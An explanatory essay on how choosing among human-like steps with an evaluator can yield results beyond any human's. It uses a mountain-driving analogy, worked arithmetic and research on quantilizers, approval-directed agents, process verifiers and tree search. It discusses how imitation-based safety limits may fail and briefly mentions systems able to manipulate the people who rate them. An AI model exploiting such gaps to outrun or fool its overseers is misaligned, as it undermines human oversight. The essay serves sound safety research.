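# Choosing among human-like steps: how step-by-step selection can become superhuman search

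## The argument and the terms it needs

Many AI systems use one component to suggest what to do and another to judge the suggestions. If the first component has learned from records of human behaviour, it will mostly suggest things a person might do. Some AI safety researchers like this arrangement because it seems to allow a system to be capable while its behaviour stays recognisably human. It also seems to limit the system, since one that only picks among human ideas should not get far beyond the best human idea. Whether this limit is real depends a good deal on how often the system gets to pick.

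Suppose a driver has to cross a mountain region she doesn't know, with thirty junctions between her and the town she wants to reach, and she has a local on the phone. At any junction, the local can name roads he might take himself. He usually names the main road, occasionally the valley road, and very rarely the forestry track. He plays the part of the *proposer*, a model that imitates people and gives a probability to each possible next step. A *step* is the unit at which the system makes a choice. Here it is one junction, but elsewhere it might be a chess move, a line of reasoning, a robot's action, or a token (the word or piece of a word that a language model writes at a time). The *evaluator* scores the suggestions. It could be the driver's own judgement, a navigation program, or a model that predicts what the driver would think. In chess it could be a game engine, and in mathematics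 a proof checker. The driver is the *overseer*, the person or group whose judgement the system should follow.

She can ask the local to describe ten complete routes and then drive the one that scores best, which is *whole-solution selection*, or best-of-n. Or she can ask him for a few roads at every junction and take the best one, which is *step-level selection*. If she commits to each road and never reconsiders, her selection is *greedy*. If she first asks what he would do at the junctions further along each road, and uses his answers to choose which road to take now, she is doing a *tree search*.

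Choosing at a junction is harder than choosing among finished routes, because she has to guess how the journey will end. The *value of a partial solution* is the expected final result from that point on, given a stated way of continuing. A road that leads into a maze of lanes may have a poor value if the local will drive the rest out of habit, but an excellent one if she will keep choosing carefully. She also depends on the local's *coverage*, which is how much probability he gives to the roads that a good route needs. If he would never mention the forestry track, she can't choose it, however careful she is.

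### Why anyone would build this

Imitation is appealing because an imitator should behave no worse than the person it imitates. In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wrote a series of essays on these designs in the 2010s, considered the simplest case, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Such a system will not plan to take over the world unless its user would have done so in its place, and one can see this without knowing how the system works inside. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues treated "what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think" as a plausible goal for an AI system. They reasoned that a system that met this goal correctly would do no worse than the trusted human would with the same capabilities.

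Some engineers want human-like behaviour for its own sake. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), Guo, Chen and colleagues built agents that choose among short segments of human-like action, which is step-level selection with a fairly large step.

An imitator is at best as good as the person it copies, and often worse. Christiano gives the example of a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human who succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the human does. By several natural measures of similarity, it therefore imitates the human best by failing every time.

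One of those measures is *KL divergence*, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a system with distribution P and a human with distribution Q, it is the sum, over every possible behaviour x, of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)), measured in nats. A robot that always fails does with certainty what the human does one time in twenty, so its divergence from the human is ln 20, or about 3 nats. A robot that stacks slowly does something the human never does, so Q(x) is zero for that behaviour and the divergence is infinite. Designers often reward an agent for good results and use KL divergence to penalise it for drifting away from a model of human behaviour. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) examines how well this penalty constrains a capable agent.

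An evaluator adds some preference for success over failure, which pure imitation lacks. It can also draw on knowledge that people have but do not use when they act. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) argues that most human knowledge is tacit, meaning that it shapes our judgements but we cannot consult it. Cunningham also argues that training on people's evaluations draws on this knowledge, while training on their answers does not. For example, the local may take the main road every morning from habit but still recognise that another route is quicker when shown the two side by side.

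### Approval-directed agents

The idea that a system could outperform its overseer by choosing one small step at a time goes back at least to Christiano's *Approval directed agents*. In the essay, an AI system called Arthur estimates how highly a human, Hugh, would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate the actions himself, because Arthur only needs to predict his ratings.

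An ideal chess player makes good moves, while Arthur makes moves that Hugh would think are good. Christiano acknowledged that this limits the quality of Arthur's decisions to the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's. He gave several reasons why someone might still want Arthur. One is that Hugh could rate small steps, such as a chess program's choices about which lines to explore, rather than the move it finally plays. If Arthur makes billions of these small decisions each second and Hugh can (hypothetically) think in depth about each, then "the resulting system can be much smarter than Hugh."

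Those two statements are compatible if the limit applies to one decision and the promise applies to the combined result of many, though they appear close together in the essay and look contradictory. Christiano made this distinction later in the essay, writing that an agent built out of approval-directed parts differs from a single approval-directed agent, and that the composite may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. He counted this as an advantage. The claim that the system could be much smarter than Hugh is not very mysterious given how much human thought it assumes. At a billion decisions a second, with one hour of Hugh's attention for each, a single second of Arthur's operation would represent more than 100,000 years of thinking.

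In the essay, Arthur may consider any action, human-like or not, and Hugh's approval is the only filter. Christiano did not rest his case on small steps. In *Learn policies or goals?* he took up the objection that approval-directed decisions can never be better than the overseer's judgement. He answered with bootstrapping, in which the overseer judges each action with the help of another approval-directed agent, so the judging team grows along with the system it judges. He called this central to his optimism.

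*Mimicry and meeting halfway* compares approval with imitation. Approval suits weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the person who rates them. Imitation suits powerful systems, which can reproduce what a person does. The choice is harder for a system that can already manipulate its user but cannot yet imitate them, a case the paper considers likely. For that case, it proposes that the human perform the task in a way the machine can copy. This limits the system to what both can do, which the paper calls the intersection of the two. If Hugh, the human, can move only by walking and Arthur, the machine, only by crawling, they have no shared way to move.

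Pairing a proposer trained to imitate humans with an approval-based evaluator borrows from both designs. Imitation limits which proposals the evaluator sees, which leaves fewer chances to fool it, and the evaluator selects for better results. The combination may also reduce a problem that Steven Byrnes raises in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). (IDA, iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's method for building such agents. Byrnes does not expect it to work very well, but he thinks the approval idea is worth saving.) Byrnes points out that human supervisors cannot rate a plan that uses concepts unfamiliar to them. If every proposal is one a person might make, the supervisor will usually understand it. The combination does not remove his other concern, that a useful system might need billions or trillions of evaluations and so must replace the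 human with a learned evaluator, whose ratings may differ from the human's.

### The ceiling claim

The objection to this argument is that if a human could have made every proposal, a human could also have made the best one.

This is right for whole solutions, and it can be quantified. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, announced Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*. A quantilizer is an agent that ranks the actions in some trusted distribution by a score and picks at random from the top fraction q. If the trusted distribution is the routes that locals drive and q is one tenth, the agent takes any given route at most ten times as often as the locals do. If locals drive into a flooded riverbed by mistake once in 10,000 journeys, the agent does so at most once in 1,000. The same cap applies to unusually clever routes, so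 one that locals find once in a million journeys will turn up at most once in 100,000 of the agent's.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* applies this to a language model trained on human text and concludes that the result is probably close to as safe as a human and not much more powerful. Harder selection gets you, at best, something like a very capable biologist on the best day of their life, and the price is steep, because the number of samples grows as 1/q while the amount of selection grows only as the logarithm of 1/q. (The essay also warns that rare samples may not resemble any human at all.)

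A fair version of the claim, though, puts the ceiling at the best that anyone in the population could manage with luck, rather than at the level of the average person. A proposer that has learned from many people can beat most of them even without an evaluator. Cunningham lists several ways this can happen. A model that gives the typical answer avoids individuals' random errors. Also, since people tend to write about what they know, a model that predicts their writing will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. A proposer built from all the region's drivers would likewise handle the quarry roads as well as the quarrymen do and the high passes as well as the shepherds do.

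### The reply

The reply accepts all of that for whole solutions and denies that it carries over to steps. In premises:

1. Good steps are usually among the human-like proposals.
2. The evaluator can tell better partial solutions from worse ones.
3. Choices at successive steps multiply.
4. So the result can lie far outside what any single human would produce.

The last line is the conclusion, and the three above it are the premises that must support it. In the driving example, the premises are that some local would suggest the best turning at most junctions, that the driver or her navigation program can tell which suggested turning leaves her better placed, and that the gains accumulate. If a local picks the best road half the time at each of thirty junctions, he drives the best route about once in a billion journeys, while a driver who chooses correctly at each junction drives it on her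 first journey.

The ceiling claim depends on what "could have made" means. A local could have driven that route in the sense that every turning is one he sometimes takes, but he would not have driven the whole route in a lifetime of trying. With ten complete routes, what he could drive in this sense and what he might actually drive stay close together, because a local came up with each route in one go. With thirty separate choices, the result can be a route made entirely of turnings he sometimes takes that he would still never drive as a whole.

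Each premise can fail. The only pass still open may be one that no local would think of. The evaluator may measure progress by straight-line distance to the town, and so lead the driver up a valley that ends at a cliff. The gain from a good choice may be lost later, as when a short cut rejoins the main road behind the same slow lorry. The evaluator's mistakes also accumulate over thirty junctions, just as its good choices do.

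The resulting strength can come from the evaluator's own skill or from combining many judgements. If the evaluator is a chess engine that already outplays every human, its choices among human moves will unsurprisingly make a strong player. The reply is more interesting when the evaluator judges no better than the overseer, since the improvement must then come from the number of judgements and the way they combine. The best-known example of step-level choice is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 using, in part, a network that had learned from human games. It owes a good deal of its strength to both sources.

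### Two readings of "superhuman"

A result may be superhuman because it is better than any human's result (*unmatched*) or because no human could produce it even with unlimited time (*unreachable*). People on both sides of the ceiling argument switch between these meanings without saying so.

Cunningham draws finer distinctions within the idea of being unmatched by comparing a computer's squared error on a set of questions with four human benchmarks: the average error of individual people, the error of their averaged answer, the error of the best single person, and the error of whoever is best on each question. He thinks imitation can easily beat the first three by reducing noise and pooling expertise. The fourth, which corresponds to beating every human's result on a given task, is much harder.

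The three premises support "unmatched" but not "unreachable". With three roads at each of thirty junctions, there are about 200 trillion routes, and the best may well beat anything a local has ever driven. Yet a local with a map and unlimited time could check them all. If the evaluator is a person's judgement, that person could also carry out the step-by-step procedure by hand. Given unlimited time and enough paper, a patient person can execute any computer program, so almost nothing counts as unreachable. The ceiling therefore holds in that sense, but it puts no useful bound on what the system can do next week.

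*When to use quantilization* makes a related distinction between speed-superintelligence, a mind that does what human minds do but faster, and quality-superintelligence, a mind that thinks better. It says that projects which imitate human reasoning can basically make only the first kind. That seems a reasonable description of what step-level selection would produce if its evaluator were no better than a human. This limit is less reassuring the faster the system is, because a plan that would have taken a careful person ten thousand years is about as good as a plan from a better mind for anyone who has to respond to it this year.

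In games, a player is "unmatched" if its rating is higher than every human player's. The usual scale is *Elo*, on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts each one's share of the points available in their games, with a draw counting as half a win. A player who is d rating points ahead should score a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), or about 64% for a lead of 100, 76% for 200 and 91% for 400. Routes and essays have no such scale until somebody decides what makes one better than another.

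## Choosing whole solutions compared with choosing steps

The premise that choices at successive steps multiply is the easiest of the three to check, because it takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose a task has 60 steps, and at each one the human-like proposer is equally likely to suggest a good or a bad option, regardless of what happened earlier. A finished solution scores one point for each good step, and the evaluator never makes a mistake. A typical human solution then has 30 good steps.

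### Six hundred samples, spent two ways

Whole-solution selection with ten draws works out as follows.

- Average number of good steps in one solution: 60 × ½ = 30.
- Standard deviation (the typical spread around that average): √(60 × ½ × ½) = √15 ≈ 3.87.
- The best of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean: 30 + 1.54 × 3.87 ≈ 36.
- Cost: 10 solutions × 60 steps = 600 step samples.

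Step-level selection with ten candidates per step gives a very different result.

- Chance that all ten candidates are bad: (½)^10 = 1/1,024.
- Chance that at least one is good: 1 − 1/1,024 ≈ 0.99902.
- Expected number of good steps: 60 × 0.99902 ≈ 59.9.
- Chance that all 60 are good: (1 − 1/1,024)^60 ≈ 0.94.
- Cost: 60 steps × 10 candidates = 600 step samples.

With the same budget, choosing among whole solutions gives 36 good steps, while choosing at each step gives nearly 60. Generating more whole solutions closes the gap very slowly. The best of a thousand has about 42 good steps, and the best of a million has about 48. A perfect solution turns up on average once in 2^60 draws, or about 1.15 × 10^18. At a billion complete solutions a second, finding one takes about 37 years on average.

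Whole-solution selection does badly here because it can't combine steps from different solutions. The winner has 36 good steps and 24 bad ones. At almost every one of those 24 places, at least one of the nine rejected solutions had a good step.

In general, with k candidates at each of T steps, there are k^T ways to take one candidate per step. Step-level selection finds the best of these with only kT evaluations, which here means the best of 10^60 combinations with 600 evaluations. However, because the options come in only two kinds, these combinations contain just 2^60 different patterns of good and bad. And in most real tasks the candidates for the second step depend on what the system chose at the first, so it never draws the continuations of the options it rejected. It then rules out nearly all of the 10^60 sequences without seeing them, and it has the best one only if it was right to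 rule out the others.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give a version of the result that doesn't need independent steps. They start from the distribution of outputs one would like to have and ask how much more often it produces a given output than the proposer does. The largest such ratio over complete outputs sets the cost of drawing whole outputs and rejecting the bad ones. The largest ratio at any single step, multiplied by the number of steps, sets the cost of working step by step, provided the evaluator knows the true value of every partial output. In the 60-step task, if only a perfect solution will do, the ratio is 2 at each step and 2^60 for the whole. (Their procedure accepts candidates at random in proportion to their value, rather than always keeping the best, but the saving is of the same kind.)

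### How far the result moves from the proposer

KL divergence is another way to compare the two methods. For whole-solution selection, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula log n − (n−1)/n, with natural logarithms, is only an upper bound on the divergence between the best of n draws and a single draw. Many researchers have used it as if it were exact. For n = 10, the bound is 2.303 − 0.900 ≈ 1.40 nats.

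The formula is almost exact when no two outputs get the same score and each output is so improbable that the n draws rarely include a duplicate. The error is then at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. This probability is usually tiny for a long piece of text, but it is at least a half for a choice between two options, and the formula can then be badly wrong.

Beirami and colleagues work through this case, a fair coin where one side is better. When the system draws n candidates, the true divergence is log 2 − h(1/2^n), where h(x) = −x log x − (1−x) log(1−x) is the entropy of a coin that lands one way with probability x. As n increases, the true divergence stays below log 2, or 0.693 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

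Divergences at successive steps add up. For text, *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) gives the condition: the expected sum of the token-by-token divergences equals the divergence between complete sequences, as long as both calculations use the same distribution of finished sequences. Beirami and colleagues use the same chain rule to bound selection in blocks by the expected number of blocks times the best-of-n formula. For the 60-step task:

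- Bound for one choice among ten: log 10 − 9/10 ≈ 1.40 nats.
- Bound for sixty such choices: 60 × 1.40 ≈ 84 nats.
- True divergence of one choice: log 2 − h(1/1,024) ≈ 0.693 − 0.008 = 0.685 nats.
- True divergence of all sixty: 60 × 0.685 ≈ 41 nats.

A perfect solution has probability 2^−60 under the proposer, so any system that produced one every time would have a divergence of 60 × log 2, about 41.6 nats. The 41 nats are therefore not a flaw of the method. Best-of-10 has a small divergence because it achieves little. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the win rate of best-of-n (how often its choice beats a single fresh draw, with ties counting half) can't exceed n/(n+1), which is 91% for ten draws.

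The two methods also differ in kind, though what this means for safety is not yet clear. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the underlying model produced every best-of-n output in full. With step-level selection, this is true only of each step, given the steps before it.

Between the two extremes, a system can choose among *blocks* of several steps. The table shows results for the 60-step task when the system draws ten candidate blocks at a time and keeps the best. Every row uses 600 step samples.

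| Steps per block | Number of choices | Expected good steps | Upper bound on KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 35.9 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 3 | 40.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 6 | 44.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 12 | 49.7 | 16.8 |
| 2 | 30 | 58.3 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 60 | 59.9 | 84.2 |

The expected score rises steadily as the blocks get shorter, but the ten draws are likely to include a perfect block only if blocks have three steps or fewer. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the point with the monkey that types Shakespeare. If the keyboard has A keys and a perfect checker looks at the text every g characters, the monkey needs on the order of A^g attempts to pass each check.

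### Measurements on language models

The closest real experiment to the 60-step task used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave a small language model the strategy and the current position, and asked it for one move at a time. For each move, their system kept sampling suggestions from the model until one had come up three more times than any other. The system made every move without an error.

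A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong has essentially no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. By the paper's formula, voting on each move with a margin of three raises that chance to about 99.9%, and the cost grows slightly faster than the number of moves. The cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per vote, so at the same error rate, voting on 10,000 moves at a time would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on each move.

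This is strong evidence that the effects of small choices multiply, but the setting was favourable. The steps were known in advance, the model's errors were mostly unrelated from one draw to the next, and the correct move was the most common suggestion. Voting can't pick out a good step that the proposer rarely suggests. It also would not help in the 60-step task, where good and bad options are equally common.

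For ordinary text, the usual starting point is *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023). It trained an evaluator to predict the final reward if the unmodified model completed a partial response, then used those predictions to choose among candidate blocks of a fixed number of tokens.

When the reward was the length of the response, choosing among six candidates per block did about as well as choosing among 50 whole responses. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, or summary quality, block-by-block selection improved on the unmodified model but fell short of whole-response selection at the same KL divergence. Smaller blocks also gave a worse trade-off between win rate and divergence. This difference between tasks makes sense because length accumulates token by token, much as the score does in the 60-step task, whereas nobody can tell from sixteen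 tokens whether a summary will be good.

Choosing block by block did better in other experiments. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), the goal was to raise the lowest of several rewards. Choosing among only four candidates every 16 tokens gave a better result than choosing among 16 whole responses of 256 tokens.

In mathematics the gains are smaller. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a small reasoning model on problems from four high-school competitions. A single attempt was right 19.4% of the time. With 256 attempts, taking the most common answer gave 39.7%, and weighting the votes by an evaluator's scores gave 43.2%. Also using the evaluator to choose among blocks within each solution gave 45.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from drawing many whole solutions, and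 the last 2.5 points are not far outside the reported error margins. The best block length was 4,096 tokens, so the system made few choices per solution.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) found no gain from choosing steps instead of whole solutions. Across 23 sets of mathematics problems, the evaluator's choice among eight whole solutions was correct 72.7% of the time. Greedy selection among six candidates at every reasoning step was correct 71.6% of the time, and raising the number of candidates to 20 gave 71.2%. These results are very different from what the arithmetic of the 60-step task would lead us to expect. At least one of the eight whole solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, but the evaluator's scores were less reliable for steps further from the end.

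So a system may not do best by choosing as often as it can. Chen and colleagues found that the best interval between checks depended on the proposer. A strong mathematical model did best when checked every third step, with a gain of about 4% on one benchmark over checking at every step, while a weaker general model needed checking at every step. This fits the table above if we change the odds. A proposer that is right 95% of the time on each step gets three in a row right 86% of the time, compared with 12.5% for one that is right half the time.

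Researchers disagree about how often to check steps when problems get harder. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) proves, within its model, that frequent checks work better when the budget is large or the problem is hard, and reports supporting experiments. Chen and colleagues found that less frequent checks became more competitive as the budget grew and tended to do better on their harder benchmark. Both could be right if evaluators are less reliable on hard problems, which Chen and colleagues suggest as one explanation.

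### What the 60-step task assumes

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that the evaluator is perfect and that the score adds up. The result depends mostly on the evaluator being perfect. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with almost the same task, a series of coin flips in which the score is the share of good flips. They keep the independent steps and the additive score but make the evaluator one step late, so that its score for a partial solution ignores the newest step. Every candidate for the next step then gets the same score, so the choice between them is random. In the 60-step task, the result drops from 59.9 good steps back to 30.

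An evaluator that gives the true value of each partial solution preserves the saving even when steps depend on each other and the score isn't a sum of scores for each step. Independence and additivity make such an evaluator easy to obtain, because it only has to judge whether each step is good in itself. Without them, as Rohatgi and colleagues note, computing the true value of a partial solution is usually intractable.

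A few mistakes also lower an additive score only slightly. Suppose imperfect selection gets each step right 90% of the time. The expected result is 54 good steps, still far better than 36, but the chance of getting all 60 right falls from 94% to about 0.2%. That may be fine for an essay, but it is close to useless for a proof, where one bad step can spoil the whole.

The advantage of step-level selection also depends on how many steps matter. Suppose success depends only on making a good choice at each of m steps. With ten whole solutions, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − 2^−m)^10, and with ten candidates per step, it is (1 − 2^−10)^m.

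| Decisive steps | Best of 10 whole solutions | Best of 10 at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 73.7% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 27.2% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 60 | about 10^−17 | 94.3% |

When only one step is decisive, the two methods are equally likely to succeed. If the proposer finds the right option at that step only 1 time in 100, both succeed about 10% of the time. Step-level selection wastes most of its draws on the other 59 steps, which don't matter. If the decisive step were known, the system could draw one candidate at each of the others and use the remaining 541 draws there, which would raise its chance of success to 99.6%.

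Real text seems to lie in between. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reward model's scores varied among candidate blocks at different points in a response. The variance fell by nearly half from the first block to the second and by more than three quarters by the fourth, so much of the outcome depended on the opening. Their system therefore drew many candidates for the first block and fewer for each later one. On grade-school mathematics with one 7-billion-parameter model, its answers beat the unmodified model's 77% of the time, against 54% for choosing among 30 whole responses with the same amount of computation. The uneven allocation mattered, because on another model, drawing the same number of candidates for every block gave slightly lower reward scores than choosing among whole responses in two of three tasks.

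Step-level selection can do worse than whole-solution selection when steps interact. Suppose that in the 60-step task, the good option at the first step scores a point but leaves the proposer with only a 1 in 100 chance of finding a good step on each later try. The bad option scores nothing and doesn't affect the other 59 steps. An evaluator that judges each step on its own will almost always choose the good option, and step-level selection then ends with 1 + 59 × (1 − 0.99^10), or about 7 good steps. Whole-solution selection does much better, because about half of its ten solutions start with the bad option, and the best of those has about 34 good steps. Step-level selection would finish with about 59 if the evaluator took into account how the first step affects later ones, but the evaluator would need some way of finding that out.

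## When repeated choice amounts to tree search

A system that selects at every step is not necessarily doing a tree search, even though the k^T possible sequences form a tree that branches k ways at each of T steps. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, point out that nobody can check every path in such a tree once it has more than a few levels. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, estimate that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and lasts about 80 moves, while Go has about 250 and lasts about 150. That makes roughly 10^123 paths for chess and 10^360 for Go.

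Greedy selection explores almost none of the tree. It can still find the path a full search would choose, but only if the score for each step already accounts for what can follow it. If a sign at every junction showed the best journey still possible along each road, a driver could take the best route without looking ahead, because whoever made the signs would already have done the searching.

(Trees are also not the only way to search. johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, objects to picturing all search as "babble and prune", where one proposes complete plans and throws out the bad ones. In the essay's example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store starts from the tightest constraint, usually the calendar, and picks a shop afterwards. A proposer that imitates human reasoning can suggest steps of that sort too, such as "decide which pass to cross first". The evaluator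 then has to score a decision about the plan instead of a road, and what its score takes into account matters just as much.)

### The main road and the pass

Suppose the driver reaches a junction where the local might suggest either of two roads. Road A is the main road and always gives a journey worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Road B climbs to a pass, where an unmarked turning leads to a journey worth 0.9. Locals take that turning only one time in ten, and every other way down gives a journey worth 0.3. A looks better from the junction, with an apparent value of, say, 0.7 against 0.5 for B.

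The best route is B and then the turning. Whether a system that selects at every step finds it depends on what the evaluator's scores measure.

| What the score measures | A | B | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the road looks now | 0.7 | 0.5 | A | 0.6 |
| The result if a local drives on | 0.6 | 0.36 | A | 0.6 |
| The result if careful selection continues | 0.6 | 0.9 | B | 0.9 |

Scoring steps by how good they look takes the least computation but guarantees nothing about the result. People tend to do this too. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment in which the best sequence of choices included large losses that led to later gains. Participants thought ahead along several branches but dropped those that looked unpromising, which is presumably how people overlook a good route that starts badly.

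To get the second row, the driver asks the local many times how he would carry on from each road, and averages the scores of the finished journeys. For B, this gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. These imagined continuations are called *rollouts*, a term from backgammon. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, written in 1996, Tesauro and Galperin (2025) had a program play out each candidate move thousands of times, with a simple base player making all the later moves for both sides. The program then made the move with the best average result.

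One of their base players was a small network trained on expert data that played at a weak intermediate level. Rollouts cut its average loss per decision from 0.040 points to 0.012, which put it about level with a strong program. Rollouts more than halved the loss per decision even for a base player that moved at random.

### What the policy improvement theorem guarantees

A *policy* is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing the next step. The value v(s) is the expected result when the human-like policy chooses every step from situation s onward. The value q(s, a) is the expected result when the system takes step a in situation s and the human-like policy chooses every step after that. By the policy improvement theorem, if a new policy's choice in every situation s has an expected q(s, a) of at least v(s), then the new policy's expected result from every situation is at least as good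 as the human-like policy's.

That condition is easy to meet because v(s) is the average of q(s, a) over the steps the human-like policy might take, and the best of several draws is on average at least as good as a single draw. A system that samples a few human-like candidates and picks the one with the highest exact value under human continuation therefore does at least as well in expectation as the human-like policy.

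The proof replaces the human-like policy's choices with the system's, one at a time. At first, the system chooses only the first step and the policy does the rest. The result cannot be worse on average than if the policy had chosen every step, because the system chose the first step by the average result when the policy does the rest. If the system then chooses the second step too, the same reasoning applies wherever the first step led, so the average result still cannot get worse. The argument repeats until the system chooses every step.

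The theorem requires exact values. If each value may be wrong by up to ε, a single choice can lose as much as 2ε, and T choices as much as 2εT. Over 60 steps with errors of up to 0.01, the loss could reach 1.2, more than the whole scale in the driving example. In a game, rollouts use the same policy for both players, so the guarantee covers only games against an opponent who plays that policy. A move that works well against that opponent may fail against a better one.

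The theorem also doesn't specify how large the improvement will be. Tesauro and Galperin were surprised by the size of theirs, since theory guaranteed only that there would be one. At the junction, a local who takes A and B equally often averages 0.48. Choosing by human continuation raises this to 0.6, as the theorem guarantees, but leaves the route worth 0.9 undiscovered. Similarly, Galperin (2025) warned in *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy* that rollouts might bring no improvement if the underlying evaluation systematically overlooked an important strategy.

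The system stays off B even though it would take the turning if it got to the top of the pass, where it would compare 0.9 with 0.3. It stays off because its scores are calculated as if a local will be driving by then. The evaluator that Mudgal and colleagues trained for text has the same property, since it predicts the reward the *unmodified* model would go on to get.

### Scoring by what the system itself will do

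Running the improvement twice fixes this. The first round produces a policy that takes A at the junction but would take the turning if it reached the pass. The second round measures values under this new policy. B is now worth 0.9, so the policy switches to B. Repeating this cycle is called *policy iteration*, and in a finite problem with exact values it ends at the best possible policy.

Doing this with rollouts quickly requires a lot more computation. Tesauro and Galperin needed about a million decisions by the base player for each decision by the improved one. A second round that naively used the improved player in its rollouts would need about a trillion base-player decisions for each new decision.

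A learned evaluator can avoid most of that computation. AlphaGo's designers trained a network to predict the winner of games between copies of a policy that had improved on human play by practising against itself. A single evaluation by this network came close to the accuracy of rollouts with the same policy and used 15,000 times less computation. AlphaGo also played better with this evaluator than with one based on the policy that imitated humans. This supports the idea that it matters which policy the score assumes will play the rest of the game, but AlphaGo also searched ahead, so the result is not a clean test of greedy selection.

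Scoring B at 0.9 can also be a mistake, because that score is right only if the system will find the turning. If the system asks for k suggestions at the top of the pass, the turning is among them with probability 1 − 0.9^k, so B is worth 0.3 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.9^k).

| Suggestions at the pass | Chance that one is the turning | True value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.46 |
| 6 | 47% | 0.58 |
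| 7 | 52% | 0.61 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.83 |

With six suggestions or fewer, the main road is the better choice. If the evaluator scores the pass at 0.9 but the system will ask for only three suggestions, the driver takes the pass and averages 0.46 instead of the 0.6 she would get on the main road. The score has to match how the system will actually continue, so if a person is going to take over halfway, the evaluator should use the value under human continuation.

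### Keeping several paths open

*Beam search* keeps the best w partial solutions instead of committing to one. At each step, it extends each of them with k candidates, scores all w × k results, and again keeps the best w. This takes about w times as much computation as greedy selection.

With w = 2, the driver keeps both A and B at the first junction even though A looks better. She then gets suggestions for the top of the pass, and if the turning is among them she sees the 0.9 before she has to choose. The evaluator never had to know in advance that B was promising. Seven suggestions are no longer a threshold either, since she can fall back on A whenever the turning fails to come up. With three suggestions she gets 0.9 about 27% of the time and 0.6 otherwise, an average of about 0.68. (This works for a planner. A driver who is already at the top of the pass can't fall back on the main road.)

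But B has to stay in the beam until its advantage shows. If two other roads also look better than 0.5, a beam of two drops B at once and never returns to it. The same happens if the turning comes five junctions later and B looks mediocre until then. Widening the beam helps, but at any practical width, a path that looks bad for long enough will still be dropped. Beam search also suits tasks where the system makes every choice. In a game, the opponent makes choices too, so the best line in the beam may depend on the opponent playing badly.

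### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search can go back to a step it has neglected. It builds a tree through many simulations, each of which influences where the next one goes. AlphaGo's version went through four stages in each simulation:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program follows the tree it has built so far, and picks each move with the formula below, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
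2. *Expansion.* Once that edge has had enough visits, the program adds the position there to the tree. For each legal move, it stores the probability that a network trained on human games gives that move.
3. *Evaluation.* It scores the position with the value network and by playing out a fast game to the end, and mixes the two scores.
4. *Backup.* It passes the score back along the path and updates the average for every move on it.

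When time runs out, the program plays the move it has visited most often. The formula, known as PUCT, picks the step a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

- Q(s, a) is the average score of all the simulations that have gone through step a.
- P(s, a) is the *prior*, the probability that the human-like proposer gives to the step.
- N(s, a) counts the visits to this step, and N(s) counts the visits to all the steps available in s. The fraction shrinks when the search visits a, and slowly grows while the search visits other steps.
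- c is a constant that sets how much the prior and the visit counts matter compared with Q.

The search mostly follows the prior at first, then mostly follows Q as visits add up. What Q measures also changes. The first simulations past a step continue more or less as a human would, and later ones increasingly follow the replies that scored well. Q averages over these simulations, so it moves from the step's value under human continuation towards its value under continued selection.

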